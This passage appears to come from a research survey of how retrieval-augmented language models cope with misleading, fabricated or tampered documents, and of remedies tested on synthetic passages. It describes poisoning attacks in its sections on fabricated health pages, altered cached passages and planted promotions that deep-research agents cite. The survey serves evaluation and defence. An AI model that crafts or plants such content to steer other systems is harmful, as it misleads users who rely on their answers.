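They tested eight models from 2023 to 2025 in five conditions. In one, the model received no documents. In two others, a retriever chose either one or five documents from the whole collection. In the last two, the model received posts collected for the claim, either of every kind or only misleading ones. The table shows the percentage of claims that each model judged correctly.

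| Model | No documents | One retrieved | Five retrieved | Posts collected for the claim | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 56.87 | 52.68 | 49.74 | 53.89 | 44.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.50 | 59.40 | 61.37 | 61.09 | 36.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.97 | 59.14 | 58.91 | 51.55 | 26.88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.06 | 56.68 | 57.59 | 52.38 | 30.57 |
| GPT-4o | 67.33 | 64.80 | 65.90 | 53.22 | 45.97 |
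| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.51 | 70.09 | 68.58 | 52.56 | 35.98 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.98 | 66.88 | 57.81 | 50.06 | 38.25 |
| o4-mini | 63.67 | 62.76 | 63.14 | 51.88 | 33.39 |

Every model scored highest with no documents. One retrieved document lowered scores by 0.9 to 4.8 percentage points, while misleading posts alone lowered them by 13 to 39 points, leaving every model below the 50 percent that guessing would achieve.

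### What the "misleading" label measures

GPT-4o's fall to 45.97 percent follows partly from how misleading documents were defined, so it doesn't measure only how easily Reddit posts mislead the model. Under the labelling prompt, GPT-4 judged whether it agreed with the claim on the basis of the document, and indirect support counted as agreement. The label therefore records which side GPT-4 thought the document took. The posts are natural text, but they were selected adversarially because this label was wrong. A model that interprets them as GPT-4 did, and relies on them, will get every claim wrong.

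Zeng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash relabel some of the documents. Agreement with GPT-4 on the supporting and misleading labels was substantial for Claude (a Cohen's kappa of 0.789) and moderate for Gemini (0.650), so the labels don't reflect only GPT-4's judgment. But this agreement means that the misleading condition puts the other models at a disadvantage too.

Not all of these posts are misinformation in the usual sense. In one case, a Reddit user's question about whether such high taxes were normal led a model to accept a claim about a tax rise. In another, a post about job figures from 2024 led a model to reject a claim about an earlier period. Both posts could be honest. The models were wrong to apply them to the claims, and a retriever that returned them would also have made a mistake.

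Another weakness of the comparison is that only 788 of the claims have a misleading post, while the scores without documents cover the whole set. If those 788 claims are harder than average, some of the drop would have occurred without any document.

The ordinary retrieval results avoid these problems because the retriever searched the whole collection without using the labels. It returned a misleading post for 21.3 percent of claims when it fetched one document, and at least one for 44.8 percent when it fetched five. GPT-4o lost only 2.5 points with one document and 1.4 with five. The paper gives no error bars, so o4-mini's losses of less than a point could be due to chance, but all eight models scored lower.

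Misleading posts also account for less of the loss than the benchmark's emphasis on them suggests. GPT-4o fell by 14 points when given every kind of post collected for each claim. Only 29.8 percent of the claims have a misleading post, so even if GPT-4o lost the full 21 points from the misleading condition on those claims, its average would fall by about 6 points. Much of the remaining loss probably came from posts that merely lacked the answer.

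### People and a corrective method on the same posts

Four people judged 64 of the claims, first from memory and then with one document each. The two who knew little about politics were more accurate with the documents, and the two with more expertise scored highly both times. The models did worse with documents, and Zeng and colleagues see a significant gap between human and machine reasoning.

The human result is less impressive given the sample, which contained 36 supporting documents, 20 misleading ones and 8 unrelated ones. Someone who believed every document and guessed on the unrelated ones would judge about 40 of the 64 claims correctly, or 63 percent. The less informed pair could have improved by trusting the supporting posts, without rejecting any misleading ones. The models' losses are more informative, because most of the documents with a clear stance pointed to the right verdict.

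Corrective RAG, a method designed to cope with retrieval errors, also did badly. It uses a small model to score the relevance of the documents and searches the web when the scores are low. Llama 2 judged 50.57 percent of the claims correctly without documents, but only 37.24 percent with Corrective RAG and the posts collected for each claim. The method searched the web in 70.1 percent of cases, and Zeng and colleagues report that the pages it found, mostly from general sources such as Wikipedia, often added noise.

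A relevance score offers little protection against a post that is relevant but wrong. Still, the experiment did not test Llama 2 with the same posts and without the correction, so it shows that the whole system did worse than no retrieval, but not that the correction itself did harm. The researchers also counted any reply other than "true" or "false" as an error, which could partly explain why the score was so far below chance.

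### Had the models already learned the verdicts?

PolitiFact publishes its verdicts, so a model may have learned them in training. Its score without documents would then be inflated, and almost any document would look harmful by comparison.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against this. The researchers asked 15 models to assign PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", to more than 6,000 claims. They measured performance by macro F1, which scores each rating on both missed cases and false alarms, then averages the six scores. A perfect score is 1. From memory alone, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3, far lower than they should have if they had memorised the verdicts.

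RAGuard is an easier test of memory because it has only two verdicts, and a model might recall that a claim was false but not how false. The 15 models also did not include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest score without documents. Memorised verdicts probably explain little of RAGuard's overall pattern, though they may have helped some models on some claims.

The same experiment shows how much RAGuard's results depend on what its retriever can find. With web search, GPT-4o's F1 score rose by 0.50, and 46 percent of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Without web search, GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.90 when DeVerna and colleagues gave it summaries of PolitiFact articles that included the verdicts. Search did not help the Gemini models, which almost never cited a page. RAGuard's collection contains only Reddit posts, so a model can never retrieve the PolitiFact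 article. The posts are natural text, but they are an unusually poor choice of sources. Google's ordinary results are less misleading, and Cattan and colleagues found misinformation in them for only 5 of 458 queries.

### Harmful and fabricated pages on the same health questions

RAGuard contains only natural documents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) compares natural and fabricated documents on 49 health questions. Twenty-two are about COVID-19, such as whether vitamin D cures it, and 27 are about other treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. The questions come from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and human assessors had already judged web pages for each. Pages count as helpful if they agree with the medical consensus and harmful if they contradict it.

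The fabricated pages come from Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*. They had a language model reword harmful pages, reverse the facts in helpful ones, or write new pages supporting the false answer. To write the new pages, the model either imitated harmful pages on the same question or other questions, or worked from only the question and the false answer.

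In the main test, each model answered a question with one page in its prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash then classified which side each answer took. The alignment rate, given here for neutrally worded questions, is the share of answers on the correct side.

| Page in the prompt | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
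| Helpful | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful, written by people | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Harmful page, rewritten | 60.7% | 55.9% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| Harmful page, paraphrased | 62.9% | 57.7% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Helpful page with facts reversed | 34.5% | 37.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
| New, imitating pages on other questions | 20.5% | 25.3% | 59.6% | 73.6% |
| New, imitating pages on the same question | 6.1% | 6.5% | 39.9% | 59.1% |
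| New, from the question and false answer | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

Natural harmful pages cut GPT-4.1's rate of correct answers on general health questions by more than half, to 38 percent. Tests with fabricated pages can understate or overstate this harm. The rate was about 61 percent with rewritten pages and about 4 percent with pages written from the question and false answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku and three open models showed broadly the same pattern. All six models are old by current standards, so the differences between the types of pages are more useful than the rates themselves.

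### Why new deception did more damage than rewritten pages

Amirshahi and colleagues attribute the difference to how freely each page could be written. A page written from scratch can argue fluently for the false answer and cover the topic broadly, while a rewritten page is limited by the original. This fits earlier findings that text addressing the question directly strongly influences models. A harmful web page may instead discuss several treatments or mention the false claim only in passing.

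How firmly a page supports the false answer probably matters too. Bigdeli and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether each fabricated page supported the answer it was meant to support. Nearly all the pages written from the question and false answer did. Among those that imitated pages on other questions, 85.2 percent did for general health and 67.9 percent for COVID-19. The models may therefore have answered some questions correctly because the page failed to state the falsehood, rather than because they resisted it.

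Neither explanation fully accounts for why rewritten pages did less damage than the harmful originals. GPT-4o may have softened the originals' claims when rewriting them. The two averages also weight questions differently, because the researchers made one fabricated page of each type for every helpful page. A question with ten helpful pages and two harmful ones therefore counts three to four times as much in the rewritten average as in the natural one.

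Pages that persuaded the models also ranked well. In tests with four rankers, pages written from the question and false answer outranked nearly all the helpful pages, up to 99.2 percent with one ranker. Rewritten and paraphrased pages often outranked fewer than half of the helpful pages, and often did worse than the harmful originals. As in the simulated webs, the rankers scored pages by their text alone. The freshly written pages were also easier to detect in one respect, since GPT-4o flagged more than half of those on COVID-19 when asked to look for adversarial content.

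Models resisted falsehoods about COVID-19 better than other health falsehoods. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained them more carefully on COVID-19 because it attracted so much misinformation. Some fabricated pages failed to take the false side, but that cannot fully explain the gap, which also appears with natural harmful pages and with the most consistently false pages. However, the natural COVID-19 pages are news articles from early 2020, which may report a doubtful treatment without endorsing it as firmly as a page that promotes one.

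### How the question is worded

Users often reveal what they already believe, so Amirshahi and colleagues wrote two more versions of each question, one presuming the correct answer and one presuming the false one. For example, Dupixent does treat eczema. In the version that presumes this, the user's doctor has recommended it and the user asks how it works. In the other, the user has heard of the treatment but does not believe in it. The table gives GPT-4.1's alignment rates for general health.

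| Page in the prompt | Question presumes the correct answer | Neutral | Question presumes the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Helpful | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| Harmful, written by people | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |
| New, from the question and false answer | 1.7% | 4.4% | 1.7% |

The user's wording mattered most when the model had no page, and a helpful page removed most of the effect. With a natural harmful page, the gap between the two loaded versions was still 18 points. With a freshly written false page, the model was almost always wrong whatever the user believed, so a test that used only such pages would miss the effect of the wording.

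Amirshahi and colleagues describe the order in the first row as consistent across models and datasets, but it has exceptions. With helpful pages on COVID-19, for example, GPT-5 answered correctly 86.0 percent of the time when the user presumed the correct answer and 95.8 percent when the user presumed the false one.

### Mixing true and false pages

Real prompts usually contain several pages, and a helpful page can partly offset a false one. GPT-4.1 answered 1.7 percent of general health questions correctly when the question presumed the correct answer and the prompt contained one of the freshly written false pages. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1 percent when it came first and 45.0 percent when it came second.

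The ratio of helpful to misleading passages had an even larger effect. When eight of ten passages were helpful, GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly. When eight were newly written false passages and two were helpful, its accuracy on general health questions fell to 4.35 percent, even when the questions presumed the correct answer. Each set had fewer than 30 questions, so one answer can change these percentages by several points.

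In another test, GPT-4.1 received the ten passages that a reranker ranked highest from all the pages, and it answered only 13.0 percent of the neutral general health questions correctly. About 94 percent of those passages were fabricated. Amirshahi and colleagues take this as evidence that retrieval is the main weakness of such systems. The reranker did favour fabricated text, but more than three-quarters of the pages it searched were fabricated. All estimates of the share of machine-written text on the web are far lower, and most machine-written pages are not deceptive.

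### Altering passages after retrieval

A fabricated document does not always contain the error its maker intended. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, found this problem in an earlier version of the experiment and reran the experiment with better controls. It simulates someone altering passages between the retriever and the generator, for example through a compromised cache. Software replaced a name, changed a number or inserted a negation in up to three retrieved passages, and a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B answered questions using those passages.

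The earlier version calculated the number of passages to alter as *m* = max(1, ⌊*kp*⌋), where *k* is the number of retrieved passages and *p* the intended share. The formula never gives zero, so the supposedly clean baseline contained an altered passage. The software also often found nothing to change. When it had to alter the numbers in all three passages, it succeeded in only 6 percent of cases. Fasolino withdrew the earlier ranking of the three kinds of alteration and regrouped the new results by the number of passages actually changed.

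| Passages altered | Correct answers lost (95% interval) | Answers that abstained | Answers containing the planted error | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% (0.0–1.3%) | 31.3% | 0.0% | 418 |
| One | 35.7% (25.0–47.6%) | 34.8% | 10.8% | 511 |
| Two | 54.0% (40.1–66.5%) | 46.0% | 23.5% | 289 |
| Three | 72.0% (51.5–92.0%) | 62.9% | 15.2% | 105 |

The second column gives the share of runs that were incorrect after the attempted alteration, among those that were correct with clean passages. Fasolino calls this the fooled rate, but that name is too strong because the model often abstained instead of repeating the falsehood. Even with three altered passages, only 15.2 percent of its answers contained the planted error. In more than half of the answers that contained a planted error, the model also declined to commit to an answer.

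Damage clearly grew with the number of altered passages, but how steeply is uncertain. The software could not alter every passage, so the rows contain different mixtures of questions. The model abstained in 31.3 percent of the runs in which nothing had changed, compared with 12.2 percent in a separate control that covered all the questions equally, so the questions whose passages could not be altered were evidently harder from the start. The intervals are also wide because there were only 37 distinct questions.

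### When clean documents lowered accuracy

Fasolino's controls also put the losses in a different light. Each had 147 runs.

| Passages in the prompt | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| None | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| True but off-topic passages | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The model scored 6 points higher with no documents than with clean retrieved ones. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers from memory, but with retrieved passages it replied that it lacked enough information. The prompt with passages included an instruction to answer only from the context, which the model followed even when it could answer correctly from memory. The prompt without documents had to use a different instruction, and the gap could be partly chance because there were so few questions. The result with off-topic passages is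 much more certain.

The instruction in this experiment had already ruled out the model's memory as a source, so the altered passages did not have to override it. RAGuard's prompt instead warned that the context might be irrelevant or wrong and told the model to use its own judgement, yet the models still did slightly worse with retrieved posts than without them. Obedience to a restrictive instruction can therefore explain Fasolino's result but not RAGuard's.

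### Planted text in open-web research

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested planted text in agents that run many searches, choose their own web pages and write a report with citations. They asked 176 questions in 11 groups, on subjects such as restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a subscription. Sites where anyone can contribute, such as Reddit and YouTube, supplied 17 to 23 percent of the pages that three open systems retrieved. These sites accounted for 12.1 percent of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4 percent in OpenAI's equivalent.

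The same pages often came up for differently worded questions on one topic, so a change to one page could affect many reports. To measure the effect without posting anything online, Zhang and colleagues intercepted the search results and added a short promotion for an invented product or business to one frequently retrieved page per topic.

| System | Altered page reached the agent | Report named the invented entity | Named it when the page had arrived |
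|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The agents found the altered pages through their own searches, and the other passages in their prompts were natural, so the test is more realistic than one that pastes a false passage into a prompt. In a version with full Reddit threads and up to three altered pages, the promotions made up less than 4 percent of the text returned, but the agents still named the invented entity in 30 to 53 percent of the runs in which they received the promotional text.

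But the experiment also favoured the planted text. Zhang and colleagues chose topics that people often consult online communities about, and altered pages they already knew the agents retrieved. The simulation had no moderators to delete the promotion and no delay before search engines indexed it. All three systems used GPT-4o mini, a weak model by current standards. The researchers did not attack the commercial systems because that would have required publishing false content.

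Results varied widely by subject. An invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45 to 100 percent of the reports whose agents had received the promotion, compared with 0 to 30 percent for an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model was more sceptical of an unknown currency. Agents rarely retrieved the altered pages on supplements for weight loss and muscle growth, apparently because few community pages appeared repeatedly in those searches.

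Moderators of online communities about supplements later reported real attempts at this kind of manipulation, so the researchers tested 460 questions adapted from such communities. The planted text reached Co-STORM for 99 questions, and 46 reports (10 percent of the total) named a compound that does not exist. The questions concerned substances with little reliable evidence behind them, so the rate for ordinary health questions could be much lower.

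### Audits of false claims already online

Audits of chatbots cover the commercial systems that Zhang and colleagues could not attack. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

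One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All the chatbots corrected the premise. On average, they debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time and did better than traditional search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots but still rejected the falsehoods more than half the time.

These results are much better than those with a single false page, and some of the remaining quarter of the chatbots' answers may not have repeated the falsehood. But the audit tested whole products, so its results don't show how much the search and the model that reads its results each contributed. A chatbot may have answered correctly because its search never returned the propaganda, because its search found a rebuttal, or because its model recognised the false story.

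Available rebuttals probably explain part of the contrast with planted promotions. NPR used prominent stories that NewsGuard had already fact-checked, and other news organisations had reported many of the underlying events. Nobody had published a rebuttal of Zhang and colleagues' invented businesses, or of Germain's hot-dog ranking before Google and ChatGPT repeated it. A chatbot that handles well-known propaganda correctly may still repeat a false claim that nobody else has written about.

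## Whether remedies tested on synthetic documents work on real ones

Researchers have proposed many techniques to make a model follow relevant documents or ignore irrelevant ones, but they often test them on synthetic documents, so the gains may not carry over to retrieved text. Corrective RAG, for example, did worse on RAGuard's Reddit posts than no retrieval. *CUB* (Context Utilisation Benchmark; Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques on the same models and documents.

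### Four ways to change how a model uses documents

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it on examples of the desired behaviour. In CUB, most of the examples were questions that came with a relevant document, an irrelevant one or no document. About 6 percent included a document that gave a false answer. The model learned to give the document's answer if the document was relevant, and otherwise to answer from memory.

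Prompting changes only the instructions. The researchers prepared 11 or 12 prompts for each dataset, some written by people and some by chatbots, and kept the one that worked best for each model on a small validation set. They also tested multi-agent prompting, in which one model works in stages, first judging whether the document is relevant. If it isn't, the model answers from memory. If it is, the model answers from the document, checks whether the answer is faithful to it, and revises if necessary.

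Contrastive decoding picks each word by calculating the next-word probabilities twice, once with the document and once with the question alone, and combining the results. The formula can give the document more influence by exaggerating the difference between the two sets of probabilities, or less by moving towards the question-only set. CUB includes one method of each kind. COIECD looks for signs of a conflict and then favours the document, and ACD reduces the influence of unhelpful documents by comparing how uncertain the model is with and without them.

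The last kind alters attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words in the prompt to the current one. PH3 looks for heads that promote the document's answer (context heads) and heads that promote the remembered one (memory heads). "PH3 +context" switches off some memory heads so that the model follows the document more, while "PH3 +memory" switches off some context heads so that it relies more on what it remembers.

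### How CUB scores an answer

The 11 models are GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, six versions of Qwen 2.5, Command A, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1. All are old by current standards, and none is a reasoning model. The researchers could reach the last three only through an API, so they tested only the two prompting techniques on them.

The documents come from CounterFact, Natural Questions and DRUID. Gold documents support the correct answer, conflicting ones support a different answer, and irrelevant ones do not help. The binary context utilisation score, or BCU, is 1 or 0 for each document:

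- For a gold or conflicting document, BCU = 1 if the model gives the answer that the document supports.
- For an irrelevant document, BCU = 1 if the model repeats the answer it gave without a document.

Without a document, Qwen 2.5 7B completed "The White Stripes originated in" with "Detroit". When a document claimed that the band came from Bristol, the model followed it and scored 1. When the document was about a comic created in Denmark, the model answered "Michigan" and scored 0, even though Detroit is in Michigan.

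A high BCU therefore does not always mean a correct answer. With a tuned prompt, GPT-4.1's average BCU on conflicting CounterFact documents rose from 25.7 to 95.6 percent, while its share of true answers fell from 72.7 to 4.4 percent. Hagström and colleagues use these false documents to imitate information that has changed since training, where following the document would be right.

### Gains that appeared mainly on CounterFact

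The table shows the BCU of four models on conflicting documents, in percent.

| Model | Technique | CounterFact | Natural Questions | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | None | 53.1 | 41.1 | 11.6 |
| | Prompting | 97.2 | 57.5 | 7.0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 90.3 | 61.9 | 18.5 |
| | PH3 +context | 99.0 | 40.9 | 40.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 36.0 | 65.6 | 23.6 |
| | Prompting | 97.8 | 66.5 | 13.8 |
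| | Fine-tuning | 47.4 | 68.8 | 1.8 |
| | PH3 +context | 96.3 | 63.6 | 50.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | None | 4.9 | 59.9 | 43.2 |
| | Prompting | 95.3 | 59.9 | 48.7 |
| | Fine-tuning | 18.0 | 64.9 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 25.7 | 54.2 | 47.0 |
| | Prompting | 95.6 | 49.2 | 60.7 |

Hagström and colleagues report that prompting, fine-tuning and PH3 +context all brought CounterFact scores close to 100 percent, without comparable gains on the other two datasets. Their full results support the CounterFact claim for prompting, where every model scored at least 92.8 percent. But CounterFact scores ranged from 42.5 to 99.4 percent with PH3 +context and from 18.0 to 93.2 percent with fine-tuning.

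On Natural Questions, prompting changed the scores of eight models by less than 3 points. It helped Qwen 2.5 1.5B considerably but lowered the scores of both GPT-4.1 models.

The starting prompts explain some of the contrast. The default CounterFact prompt gave most models only a statement and a sentence to complete, while the prompts for the other datasets included instructions and worked examples. Better prompting therefore had more room to improve results on CounterFact. Hagström and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether some of the other techniques also help only when the original prompt is poor. A fairer comparison would start from a good prompt on every dataset.

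### Following relevant documents and ignoring irrelevant ones

A deployed system could retrieve any of the three kinds of document, so a technique has to work on all of them. None of the seven did so consistently. PH3 +context raised Qwen 2.5 7B's BCU on conflicting CounterFact documents by 60 points but lowered it on irrelevant ones from 79.0 to 16.7 percent. ACD had the opposite effect on Qwen 2.5 32B on Natural Questions, raising its score from 39.7 to 57.6 percent with irrelevant documents and lowering it from 66.7 to 56.1 percent with conflicting ones.

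The net gains on Natural Questions and DRUID were close to zero when averaged over all models and document types. Multi-agent prompting was among the steadier techniques. It raised GPT-4.1's BCU on irrelevant Natural Questions documents from 52.2 to 76.0 percent, but lowered it by 2 points on gold documents and 8.5 on conflicting ones. Some of its success with irrelevant documents is automatic, because once the model labels a document irrelevant, it gives its original answer and scores 1.

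The relevance check can fail when a document contradicts the model. On CounterFact, models sometimes answered that a document was irrelevant because a fact in it was wrong, although the prompt included an instruction not to judge the document's accuracy.

### Model size on CounterFact

Larger models generally used documents better on Natural Questions and DRUID. Hagström and colleagues report the reverse on CounterFact and suggest that its one-sentence documents contain too little information to override the stronger memories of large models.

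The evidence for a reversal is weak. Among the Qwen models, the correlation between size and BCU on conflicting CounterFact documents was −0.01. The instruction-tuned versions' scores fell as size increased, from 31.7 to 25.9 to 4.9 percent, but the largest base model scored 77.6 percent, more than either smaller base model. Command A, which has 111 billion parameters, scored 100 percent. Instruction tuning was more clearly associated with low scores (correlation −0.36).

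Thin documents can't be the whole explanation either. GPT-4.1 mini followed only 2.6 percent of the conflicting sentences with the default prompt but all of them with a tuned one, even though the sentences were the same length both times.

### How realistic are the realistic documents?

The conflicting Natural Questions documents are also synthetic. The researchers took the original Wikipedia passage and replaced the answer with a random date or a wrong answer from a language model. They manually checked 200 samples and judged 90 percent adequate. Both datasets therefore contain edited text, but CounterFact uses single sentences and Natural Questions uses long passages. Comparing them shows that gains on very simple documents may not carry over to longer ones, but provides little evidence about natural conflicts.

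The irrelevant Natural Questions documents are real paragraphs from the same Wikipedia page as the answer. But for 14 percent of them, at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer when given the paragraph, so some of these paragraphs may contain or reveal the answer. One, paired with a question about what weapon the grim reaper carries, consisted only of the page heading "Scythe".

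DRUID's text is natural, but its "conflicting" label means that the evidence does not match the fact-checkers' verdict, not that the document contradicts the model's memory. In 2,077 (84 percent) of the 2,479 conflicting samples in the validation and test sets, the evidence is insufficient to settle the claim and the expected answer is "None", so the score mostly measures whether the model abstains.

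After fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 7B's BCU on these documents fell from 23.6 to 1.8 percent, but its agreement with the fact-checkers' verdicts rose from 57.6 to 74.8 percent. The training had taught it to answer from memory when a document did not help, which lowers BCU even if the answer is right. The higher agreement does not prove that the model had better knowledge, because about three-quarters of the claims were false and a model could do as well by always answering "False".

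Only 0.4 percent of DRUID's test samples, or about 17, are irrelevant. In the researchers' analysis of the trade-off, one of the two best combinations of model and technique resisted 94.12 percent of these documents and the other resisted 100 percent, a difference of one document. The 95 percent confidence interval for a score of 16 out of 17 runs from about 71 to almost 100 percent, so DRUID provides little evidence about which techniques help a model ignore irrelevant text.

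CounterFact also covers a narrow range of subjects. In CUB's version, 80 percent of the facts are about capital cities, which seldom change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes experiments in which documents changed models' answers more easily on fixed facts than on facts that change regularly. If that holds for the techniques in CUB, a test on capitals will overstate how well those techniques help a model accept new information, which is a main reason for using retrieval.

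### What attention heads found on CounterFact do elsewhere

Researchers also use CounterFact to explain how models work internally. Ortu and colleagues used it to identify attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia that seemed to favour the remembered fact by suppressing the false one in the prompt. Campregher, Chen and colleagues reproduced the main results in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), then put the true statement in the prompt instead. When they multiplied the heads' attention by 5, GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 90 percent of the time, and when they multiplied it by 10, less than 70 percent. Heads that suppress only falsehoods should have had no effect, so these heads apparently suppress copying in general, including the copying of correct information.

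The heads also depended on features peculiar to the dataset, such as subject names that contain the answer, like "Honda Aviator". Such names appear in 62.3 percent of the GPT-2 prompts. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71 percent of those prompts and only 23 percent of the others, so much of the apparent recall was probably copying. The type of answer also mattered. One head in Pythia favoured the false answer when it was a place and the true answer when it was a language.

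Hagström and colleagues likewise used CounterFact to find the heads for PH3, though they tuned how many heads to switch off on each dataset. PH3 +memory is meant to make a model rely more on its memory. On DRUID, it instead made Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer "None" to almost everything. The model's BCU fell from 87.8 to 3.1 percent on gold documents and rose from 57.1 to 81.4 percent on conflicting documents, the highest in the benchmark. Labels such as "memory head" are therefore reliable only for the kind of prompt researchers used to find the head.

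CounterFact remains a standard test for such methods. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) uses it with prompts that label the old fact "Previously" and the new one "Currently". Retrieved pages seldom label old and new facts this clearly.

### Why newer remedies still rely on edited passages

*FIDES* (2026), which proposes a decoding method, gives a good reason to test remedies on edited text, arguing that a fixed passage separates a generator's failure to use evidence from a retriever's failure to find it. But such a test cannot show how much a remedy would improve a whole system.

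Some newer studies also check whether a remedy does harm when the passage is correct. *Accept or Repair* (2026) tests contrastive decoding on Natural Questions passages with swapped answers and on the unedited originals, so the comparison is nearly matched. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) tests TRACE, a fine-tuning method, with correct and with wrong documents. Given wrong documents, Qwen 2.5 7B scored between 8 and 13 percent on three tasks with ordinary RAG prompting and between 37 and 48 percent with TRACE. Given correct documents, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with TRACE scored between 85 and 92 percent. So training can make a model resist wrong documents without making it reject correct ones, at least in conflicts that researchers constructed.

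### Training on synthetic noise

Training may transfer better than the other techniques if the examples are varied enough. But Amiraz and colleagues found that training on their hardest distractors helped mostly on test passages of the same kind. *Lost in the Noise* also tests training, using a dataset called NoisyInstruct that mixes random documents and chat logs with distractors that a language model wrote. The researchers used it for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and for reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for its own answers. The most successful version also rewarded the model for picking out the helpful information while reasoning.

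Averaging the scores on the benchmark's three RAG question sets gives the following results, in percent.

| Model | Distractors in the test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with the added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Random documents | 58.2 | 34.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | Generated | 26.5 | 18.4 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | Random documents | 49.4 | 41.7 | 51.0 |
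| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | Generated | 18.4 | 16.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | Random documents | 56.4 | 30.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | Generated | 48.3 | 30.4 | 53.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered every average, which the researchers attribute to the models forgetting earlier skills. Reinforcement learning helped all three models with generated distractors, but only the largest gained more than 2 points with random documents. That gain is not clear evidence that training on synthetic text helps with real text, because the training set also contained random documents. The test documents also did not come from a search engine.

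Training noise can come from the document collection itself instead of a language model. *OpenDecoder* (2026) replaces the lower half of each list of retrieved passages with lower-ranked and random passages from the same collection. The selection is artificial but the text is unedited, so the model is at least trained on the kind of writing it will process in use.

The most encouraging result comes from *RAGShaper* (2026), which generates distractors and uses them to train agents that search for evidence. Agents trained with the distractors gave exactly the expected answer 48.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 33.8 percent for agents trained only on clean examples. Accuracy fell most without distractors on AmbigQA and Bamboogle, question sets written by other researchers, so the benefit extended beyond the generated training tasks. However, the clean version also left out demonstrations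 of how to recover from noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distractor text.

Researchers can also train the retriever on synthetic data. In *RAGSYNTH*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) generated questions about real documents and used them to train both retrievers and generators. Models trained on questions about a guide to the Zelda video games also improved on questions about university websites and software manuals. This suggests the gains transfer between subjects, but the test questions came from the same framework as the training questions, so it is uncertain whether the gains extend to questions that users write.

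## What a benchmark score says about real use

In *RAGSYNTH*, the documents were real, but a language model wrote the questions. Many recent benchmarks work this way, so a test with natural documents can still have synthetic questions.

A company may use a benchmark score to estimate how often its system will answer correctly, to choose between two systems, or to find out whether a system can fail in a particular way. A test can serve one of these purposes and not another. If every system scores 20 points higher on generated questions than on real ones, the test overstates accuracy on real questions but still ranks the systems correctly. A test with planted false pages can reveal a failure but not how often users will encounter it. Some failures in controlled tests hardly matter in use. For example, moving the relevant passage changed accuracy in prompts that researchers had arranged, but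 reordering retrieved passages made little difference.

### The same systems on human and generated questions

Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, ranked the same RAG systems on human-written and generated questions. They used two public sets, SQuAD and ASQA, and two sets of questions that people had asked chatbots at the software company Pega. Each set supplied 94 to 100 human questions. GPT-4o then wrote 100 more questions, with answers, from documents in each collection.

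To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's τ. If the two tests agree on the order of *C* pairs of systems and disagree on *D* pairs, then:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one reverses the other. Four systems make six pairs, so if the rankings disagree on one pair, the value is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

In the first experiment, four systems used GPT-4o mini as the generator and differed only in retrieval. Three retrieved up to one, five and ten chunks respectively, and the fourth retrieved ten with no minimum similarity to the question. The rankings mostly agreed, with τ averaging 0.84 over the four question sets for BLEU, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and 0.67 for two other measures of similarity to the reference.

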